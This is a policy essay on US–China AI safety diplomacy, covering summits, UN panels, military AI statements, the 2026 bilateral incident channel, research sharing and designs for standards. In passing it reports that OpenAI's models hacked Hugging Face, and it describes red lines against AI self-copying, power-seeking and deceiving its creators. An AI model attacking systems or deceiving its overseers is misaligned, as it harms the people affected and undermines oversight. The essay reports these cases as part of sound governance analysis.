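Since 2025, American officials have often argued against AI rules on the grounds that China might not adopt similar ones. David Sacks, then the White House's main AI adviser, defended Trump's decision to cancel Joe Biden's order on AI, which had made companies report on their safety tests. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Critics of democracies-only talks describe almost exactly this fear that a rival will have looser rules.

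It's less clear that the fear caused the decision. Sacks was responding to DeepSeek's R1, which came out the same day Trump cancelled the order, so R1 can't have been the reason. Trump had also promised during his campaign to cancel the order.

Other politicians have made similar arguments. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, said when announcing a hearing in May 2025 that the United States should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". He repeated in September that beating China should come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Hegseth went furthest, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where AI doesn't reliably do what people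 want.

Companies have used the argument too. Transformer reports that OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for the 2025 plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 also allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause could apply to an American competitor as well as a Chinese one. The company promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

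Most of these people were talking about China's progress rather than its rules. Cruz complained about European regulation, and Hegseth didn't mention anyone's standards. A common standard would address Sacks's question about whether China would accept the same burdens, but not the concern that any delay is dangerous while China is close behind.

Regular work between American and Chinese testers might still correct some mistakes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that American policymakers often hear, wrongly, that China has little intention of regulating AI and hardly discusses its risks. Working together would make these claims harder to believe. But some people don't want to be corrected. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the technology industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting two Chinese experts at the Capitol in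 April 2026 to discuss AI risks.

The US government has also tightened its approach while still talking about a race. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes Trump's June order on examining models before release as a major change of direction. China had not changed its rules to match. But the US review is voluntary, so a company feeling pressure from a competitor could skip it.

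By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work supported a coordinated slowdown to make AI safer, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump believed the warnings these companies had made about China for years, and he refused, citing the competition with China.

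## What have AI talks that included rivals achieved?

AI talks that included China have so far produced many declarations but almost no standards. If leaving China out splits standards, including it should produce common ones at least some of the time. By September 2026, American and Chinese officials had spent almost three years attending the same AI summits, UN debates and conferences on military AI. That month, Trump refused a slowdown, but his government agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

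### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Did the US sign? | Did China sign? | Governments' main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Study the dangers of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Propose danger thresholds before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects |

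At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Wu defended the open release of AI models and every country's right to develop AI. Bill Drexel, an American defence researcher, took Wu's point about the right to develop AI as a complaint about American chip controls.

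The most practical work at Bletchley took place on the second day, in a session without China. Ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. Cuéllar (2023) writes in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China also joined this commitment, but the British government's list of participants omits China. In the final, closed session, Sunak, Kamala Harris, other Western leaders and the heads of AI companies discussed how best to engage China, among other questions. Cuéllar mentions no Chinese official among those present.

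Of the ten founders of the AI safety institute network, all but Kenya had taken part in the testing session. So the network grew out of the part of the summit that left China out. The discussions that included China led mainly to further summits and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report that summarises evidence but does not set standards. It draws on experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's.

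On the first day of the Seoul summit, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU met online and agreed to link their safety institutes. On the second day, China joined a larger meeting of ministers, where 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit. China did not sign, but the countries that did never produced the thresholds, so China's reluctance can't be the reason there are none. The most specific promises in Seoul were the AI companies' pledges on safety frameworks.

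The United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement in Paris. Vice President Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. About 60 countries signed, including China, which had sent a vice-premier.

More than 80 countries, including the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently didn't consider the declaration a form of it.

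The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which didn't require either country to test, limit or report anything. Drezner would call both declarations sham standards, but the Bletchley summit also led some Chinese experts to set up their own safety institute.

### What the UN has set up

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States wrote one on safe and trustworthy AI, China wrote one on helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

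The General Assembly went further in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve as individuals, and no country can have more than two. They publish a yearly summary of the evidence but don't recommend policies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which called the panel an overreach.

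The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 and was open to every UN member. The Assembly had asked the chairs only for a summary of the discussion, not a negotiated text, so the meeting could not have adopted a safety standard. The remit of both the panel and the Dialogue also excludes military AI.

The AI panel might still lead to standards. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. But the United States took part in the climate panel from the start, whereas it voted against the AI panel in 2026.

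The heads of two American AI companies have been much keener on the UN than their government. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Amodei said that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." He wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

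This plan is more inclusive than the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June. China and Russia can both veto Security Council resolutions. The two plans are compatible if the coalition handles chips and defence while all countries work together against biological weapons. But China might not want to cooperate on biological weapons while the coalition tries to contain it through chips and defence.

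Other speakers distrusted safety rules that the leading companies might write. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described how his company had tried to defend itself after OpenAI's models hacked it that summer. The safeguards on closed American models blocked the company's requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

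Trump had told the General Assembly earlier that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### Military AI

| Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
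| Statement on nuclear weapons, Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China | Yes | Yes |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries | No | No |

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of conferences on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The hosts did not invite Russia to the first, in The Hague, but China came and endorsed the call to action, a short and general request that governments keep talking and develop their own national policies.

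The Seoul blueprint went into more detail. It covered preventing anyone from using AI to help spread weapons of mass destruction, and keeping humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. About 30 of the 96 countries that sent representatives, including China, did not endorse it.

By the time of the conference in A Coruña, Spain, the United States had stopped endorsing too. Only 35 of the 85 countries there backed a list of 20 principles, which included clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while rivals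 move fast.

Support fell as the texts became more specific, but specificity may not fully explain the decline. The United States endorsed the detailed text in 2024 under Joe Biden and rejected a similar one in 2026 under Donald Trump, so the change of president alone could explain the American refusal.

The US-led political declaration began at the Hague conference as a separate project. Its members agree to review military AI for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most important uses, test the systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These commitments are fairly practical, though each country decides how to meet them. China has not joined. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other countries joined.

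When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. Only two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the passage on nuclear weapons in the Seoul blueprint.

The Lima statement was narrower than the blueprint. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the blueprint also covered everything critical to informing that decision, such as the systems that warn of an attack, and included about 20 other commitments. China may also have preferred dealing with the United States as an equal to signing a text that American allies had organised, but its government hasn't explained why it treated the two texts differently.

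The Lima statement sets a limit on AI that both countries accept, so it counts as a standard, though a very basic one. Nobody can verify that either country is complying. Neither is known to have wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by agreeing.

### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

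At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that several former American officials supported this because they thought the talks would reveal something about China's advances and weaknesses. Others fear the reverse, that safety talks would leak American secrets to China. Both could happen, and officials on each side presumably hope to learn more than they give away.

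The talks did not make the two governments friendlier about AI. Around the time of the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's written account of the outcome, lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two countries would establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents.

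*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are almost the same. The Chinese text calls the technology AI, but the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the two sides had agreed to use it.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much each side would have to tell the other. For example, would the United States have had to tell China when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face? An American company was responsible, but a similar model might have attacked a company in Shanghai.

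A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement included a promise to finish a separate memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

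Bessent has described a more ambitious dialogue than the one in the written statements. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", and specified that this meant tests before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Exchanging these practices would be a step towards joint tests like those the institute network runs. But this was an American official's expectation, and China had not promised it in writing.

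Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They had about an hour to cover AI, trade, farm exports, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

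The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement.

| Subject | In writing | What Bessent said |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | It should include methods for testing models before release |
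| Incident channel | The two countries will set one up | It will let them alert each other to serious incidents |
| Human control | Xi's general call for it, in China's account of Shenzhen | Both leaders agreed on it for military decisions |

Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways in the same interview, saying at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major" operations. A missile-defence system that fires automatically would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Counting it as a standard would be unwise until both governments publish the same text.

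Trump has been less enthusiastic than his Treasury secretary. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to stay under human control. American officials may be able to build a working channel even if the president dislikes rules, but they would struggle to use it to agree on common limits.

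### Talking while tightening chip controls

The United States has repeatedly talked to China about AI safety and restricted its access to chips at almost the same time:

- **Bletchley:** The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit.
- **Lima:** It announced another large package on 2 December 2024, about two weeks after Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement.
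- **Shenzhen:** It tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met. The new limits covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

China came to Bletchley and to Shenzhen despite US chip controls, which is good evidence that the United States doesn't have to choose between safety talks and the controls. It also weakens one of the arguments for excluding China, that talks would tempt democracies to ease the pressure. According to Roytburg, loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, but they were tighter two months later.

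It is harder to say whether the controls have made the talks less productive. Drexel told Henshall after Bletchley that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China", and that even narrow cooperation would be difficult. American diplomats complained to Drexel that China tended to put its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of common interests such as climate and space debris. But Drexel also thought that China might want stricter international safety rules if its leaders came to believe the controls had made it impossible to keep up.

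Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations. That precedent is relevant, but it makes an AI safety agreement look easier than it would be. The two superpowers mostly agreed to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, while an AI safety agreement would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

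### Standards or declarations?

Very little of what the United States and China have agreed to counts as an AI safety standard. The Lima statement sets a limit, though a vague one. The incident channel could become a reporting standard once the two governments decide what counts as an incident. The companies that signed the Seoul promises, including a few Chinese ones, accepted the idea of danger thresholds, but each sets its own. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the Hague call to action are far from being standards.

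Groups without China have done somewhat better, mainly through the safety institutes' joint tests. But they have not produced strict standards either. The G7's code of conduct is voluntary, and the countries that promised in Seoul to set thresholds failed to do so.

The comparison is also unfair to inclusive talks, because China has mostly attended large meetings where ministers read out speeches and approve a text that officials drafted beforehand. Such meetings produce few technical standards, whoever attends. Chinese and Western engineers have made much more progress in SC 42, though not on the dangers of frontier models. Nobody has yet asked Chinese government testers to join the kind of exercise the institutes run, so we don't know whether including them would work.

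### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to try again in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. In September he presented Britain as an honest broker that could arrange a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and set out four "guardrails":

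1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third could become real standards, because governments could agree on a deadline for reporting accidents or on what outside experts are allowed to see. The first is much harder, because governments can't require companies to use a method that nobody has invented. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

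Burnham's plan has one clear advantage over the earlier summits, because it will give governments something specific to accept or reject. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

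The G20 is a sensible size for this because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU but has far fewer members than the UN. It works by consensus, so the American or Chinese government could block or weaken the Compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham needs both governments' support.

China may doubt that Britain is a neutral broker, since Britain helped found the institute network without China. The American government could be the bigger obstacle. Trump has rejected global control of AI at the UN, and independent checks on American labs would go further than his voluntary scheme.

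Burnham is also putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), although members of Parliament have pressed for stronger oversight at home. So if Trump or Xi turned down the Compact, Britain could end the year without an international standard or a law of its own.

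## What can rivals share about AI safety without helping each other compete?

Some of the information that developers would disclose under Burnham's Manchester Compact could also help a rival build better AI, as could much AI safety research.

Some safety methods make models more useful as well as safer. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes them less likely to give harmful advice, but also much better at following instructions. Other safety work involves secrets. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon draws on expert knowledge of such weapons, and a study of how AI might attack a country's power grid shows where the grid is weak.

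### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at four things that could go wrong when rivals do safety research together:

1. The work could advance the most capable AI in the world, including its dangerous abilities.
2. It could help the rival catch up.
3. It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
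4. It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then grade four areas of research for each risk. Verification means finding ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, including companies' safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of the models.

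| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

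None of the 16 grades is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other two areas, but they don't advise against cooperating on those.

These grades are the researchers' own judgements and don't account for how useful the work would be. All the researchers worked at North American or European institutions, so the grades may also miss some Chinese concerns. For instance, officials in Beijing might worry more about foreign inspectors.

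Protocols got the best grades because they mostly record what everyone already knows, so neither side learns much from them. They could still be valuable. For example, the planned US–China channel still lacks a common definition of an AI incident, and agreeing on one would reveal almost nothing. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies have used the UN's telecoms agency to promote standards that suit them, as Air Street Press complained, but consider this the exception.

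Evaluations matter more for the arms race, since two governments with incompatible tests can't tell how dangerous each other's models are. The sensitive part is often the technique for getting the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks. The same technique can help testers find out how dangerous a model is and help developers make a better product. The software that runs the tests is much less sensitive, and the British institute already gives away its own, Inspect.

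Verification research could help a company prove that a test score is genuine, or that it kept to an agreed limit on computing power, without showing anyone its model. Most of these methods are still experimental. A rival that helped develop one might build in a hidden way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

However, the good grades are for research on verification, and letting foreign inspectors into a data centre could reveal more, such as how its owners protect it. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over one another's territory but limiting the resolution of their cameras. That worked for nearly two decades, until the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

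### Do American and Chinese researchers still work together?

Many American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data in the study by Bucknall and colleagues. But most American papers on the subject had no foreign co-authors.

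Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) figures cited in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In a separate analysis, ETO, which is based at Georgetown University, found that the number of joint papers grew by only 3% in a year when the whole field was booming.

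Other data suggest that research ties between the two countries are weakening. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, followed by "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reaches a similar conclusion from more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. WIRED found that about 3% of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

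These findings are compatible because the number of joint papers can rise while their share falls. Researchers also use each other's work without meeting. In the WIRED analysis, more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions relied on Meta's Llama models, and more than 60 papers by American authors used Alibaba's Qwen.

A dispute over NeurIPS in spring 2026 may widen the gap. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese scientific bodies then approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making the events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist who was helping to organise NeurIPS, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." German chemists felt much the same when they set up their own committee on atomic weights in the 1920s.

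China also has more to offer than it used to. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language papers on AI safety with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. The American papers average 48 citations each, compared with 36 for the Chinese papers. Americans probably still know more about testing frontier models, but they would now learn from sharing too.

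### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when its engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were at bases run by allies. The first locks were fairly simple, but later versions sat deep inside the weapon and could disable it after several wrong codes.

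American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a nuclear war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American precautions in a public speech in Michigan that he expected Soviet officials to read. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States could share the basic designs because both sides wanted to prevent an accidental war and early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

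Thirty years later, China asked for help with locks for its own weapons, and the United States refused. By then the technology was so closely tied to weapon design that officials feared sharing it would reveal too much.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and not in others. He argues that sharing depends a lot on how complicated the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but with a complicated device, the other side's engineers also need practical know-how that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work together. Those experts need enough trust and experience to know what they can discuss without revealing secrets.

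The best example is from the 1990s, when American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on fairly sensitive safety and security problems. Some had met in 1988, when each country measured one of the other's nuclear tests in a joint experiment. American and Chinese weapons scientists had much less history together, and their exchanges ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

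The two cases differed in more than personal trust. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia needed money, and the American government feared that somebody would steal a Russian warhead. It had no such fear about China. Still, the scientists' earlier contacts let them start quickly once their governments wanted them to.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson about early contact between experts, but warns that helping China make AI safer might also help it make AI more capable. It therefore suggests that the United States discuss risk management and incident reporting with China instead of technical matters.

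Many AI safety methods also make the model more capable, unlike a lock on a bomb, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This rule is sensible in principle, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, so it is most useful for extreme cases. A country loses nothing by sharing a way to screen orders for dangerous DNA, because it makes no model more capable. A technique that gets much better answers out of a model is probably worth keeping secret.

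Sheehan is more willing than RAND to discuss testing methods, including tests for whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. If the details are too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach. RAND's advice better protects American secrets, but following it strictly would leave the two countries' tests as hard to compare as they are now.

### How expert dialogues work

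Track 2 dialogues are one way for experts to get to know each other before their governments need them to. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, give organisers advice based on past meetings of this kind:

- **Confidentiality:** Participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Organisers can also keep some of the names secret.
- **Place and guests:** A fairly neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland is best. People from third countries can make the event feel less like a contest between the United States and China.
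- **Topics:** Organisers should avoid military uses of AI and ask participants not to share technical details that would help to build more powerful systems.
- **Readout:** The group should consider publishing a statement of what it agreed.

A published readout can report shared conclusions while keeping confidential who argued for what. Guest and colleagues add that a public statement of shared worries would give developers in each country less reason to assume that those in the other will skip safety measures.

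Participants in unofficial talks can't commit their governments or companies to anything. Chinese participants also tend to have closer ties to their government than American participants do to theirs, which may restrict what they can say. Guest and colleagues also warned that people at home might accuse participants of helping an adversary, much as critics later attacked Bernie Sanders.

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023. IDAIS lists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, among the participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

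In Beijing in 2024, IDAIS proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, calls on states to prepare for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on verification.

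The Singapore Consensus is broader and more technical. The first version, in 2025, set out research priorities shared by more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

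Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also contributed, as did a think tank that belongs to China's industry ministry. Nobody from the American institute is listed as a contributor. Testers from allied countries have therefore already met Chinese experts to discuss AI testing, even though China is outside their network.

The 2026 document compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information because any crash frightens passengers everywhere. It says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many scientific findings often has "little to no competitive cost". This is more optimistic than the study it relies on, by Bucknall and colleagues, although several people worked on both. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect because AI safety information, unlike an aircraft accident report, might help a rival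 build a weapon.

These dialogues have produced much agreement but no binding standards, and it's hard to tell how much they have changed what companies do. The Shanghai–Concordia framework also has red lines, and the leaders of both organisations behind it helped steer the Singapore Consensus, so the ideas may well have spread through these meetings. But the same ideas also appear in publicly available papers.

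Some dialogues do more modest work, such as defining terms. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, and they updated a joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026. A shared glossary is useful because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on AI safety might mean models that escape human control, while a Chinese official might think of censorship or hackers.

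### Between exclusion and full openness

Governments don't have to choose between a closed club and sharing everything with everyone. There are at least four designs in between:

| Design | How it works | Fear it answers | Fear it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club with open entry | A small group writes standards and admits any country that meets them | Reluctant countries will water down the rules | Outsiders will write their own rules instead |
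| Tiers of access | All members share basic information, but only trusted ones share sensitive tests | Talks will leak secrets | Rivals still can't compare the most important results |
| Bilateral channel beside a club | Allies work together while the United States and China talk directly | An accident or misunderstanding will speed up the race | Standards will split, and other countries will have no say |
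| Common tests, separate enforcement | Countries use the same tests, but each government decides what to do about its own companies | Foreigners will control our companies | A government will ignore bad results or lie about them |

A club is open only if a country can meet its conditions without changing its political system. Conditions about conduct, like those set for the Soviet psychiatrists, would allow this.

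The club would also need to give outsiders a reason to join. The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. This might work well on a Chinese company that wants to sell in Europe, but it would have less effect on a company that sells mainly in China or gives its models away.

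Tiers of access already exist. At Bletchley, China signed the declaration but missed the session on testing. The grades from Bucknall and colleagues suggest a better way to divide the tiers, with incident definitions and ordinary tests open to everyone and weapons tests limited to a few. The outer tier could still become a place for speeches while all the real work happens in the inner one. Clear rules for joining the inner tier would help, because a country that knew how to qualify would have less reason to see it as a clique.

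The bilateral channel is closest to what the United States and China have been setting up since September 2026. In Sheehan's version, "AI safety in parallel", each country would improve safety for its own reasons and learn enough about the other's efforts not to assume the worst. The approach doesn't require a binding agreement or even trust.

Sheehan thinks officials can often tell from detailed conversations whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. They probably can, but the conversations don't show whether the other side will do anything about it. Experts can also be fooled, as the IAEA's advisers were by the first Soviet account of Chernobyl.

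Sheehan also says the United States should refuse to loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because half-hearted safety work would fail. Refusing would keep the talks from becoming a trade negotiation. But China would then have to want the talks for their own sake, and Xi reportedly asked for looser controls in September.

Common tests that each country enforces separately fit the present disagreements best. Under the Venice proposal, developers would show their own governments that their systems won't cross agreed red lines. China could keep its rules on political speech, and the United States could keep its checks voluntary. Gilligan's argument applies here, since countries with different policies would still benefit from comparable results.

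But if developers know the questions on a common test in advance, they can train their models on the answers, so the scores mean little. If one country keeps the questions secret, the others can't check whether the test is fair. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing systems that let one party run a private test on another party's private model. Rivals could use such a system without seeing each other's material, though both would have to trust the system.

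In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that starts with the United States and China rather than with a group of democracies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly every other country through benefits, pressure and, if necessary, sanctions.

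The agreement would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban is strict, since DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. To make cheating difficult, any group of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. The countries would also restrict research that could lead to superhuman AI.

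This plan does far more than any of the four designs in the table to answer the fear that a rival is secretly racing ahead, but to do so it accepts most of the drawbacks that supporters of exclusion want to avoid. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead and might expose secrets to inspectors, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

However, their reasoning about whom to start with also applies to smaller agreements. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Downs and colleagues would begin with the countries that most want strict rules, but those may not be the countries that must join for a limit on dangerous development to work.

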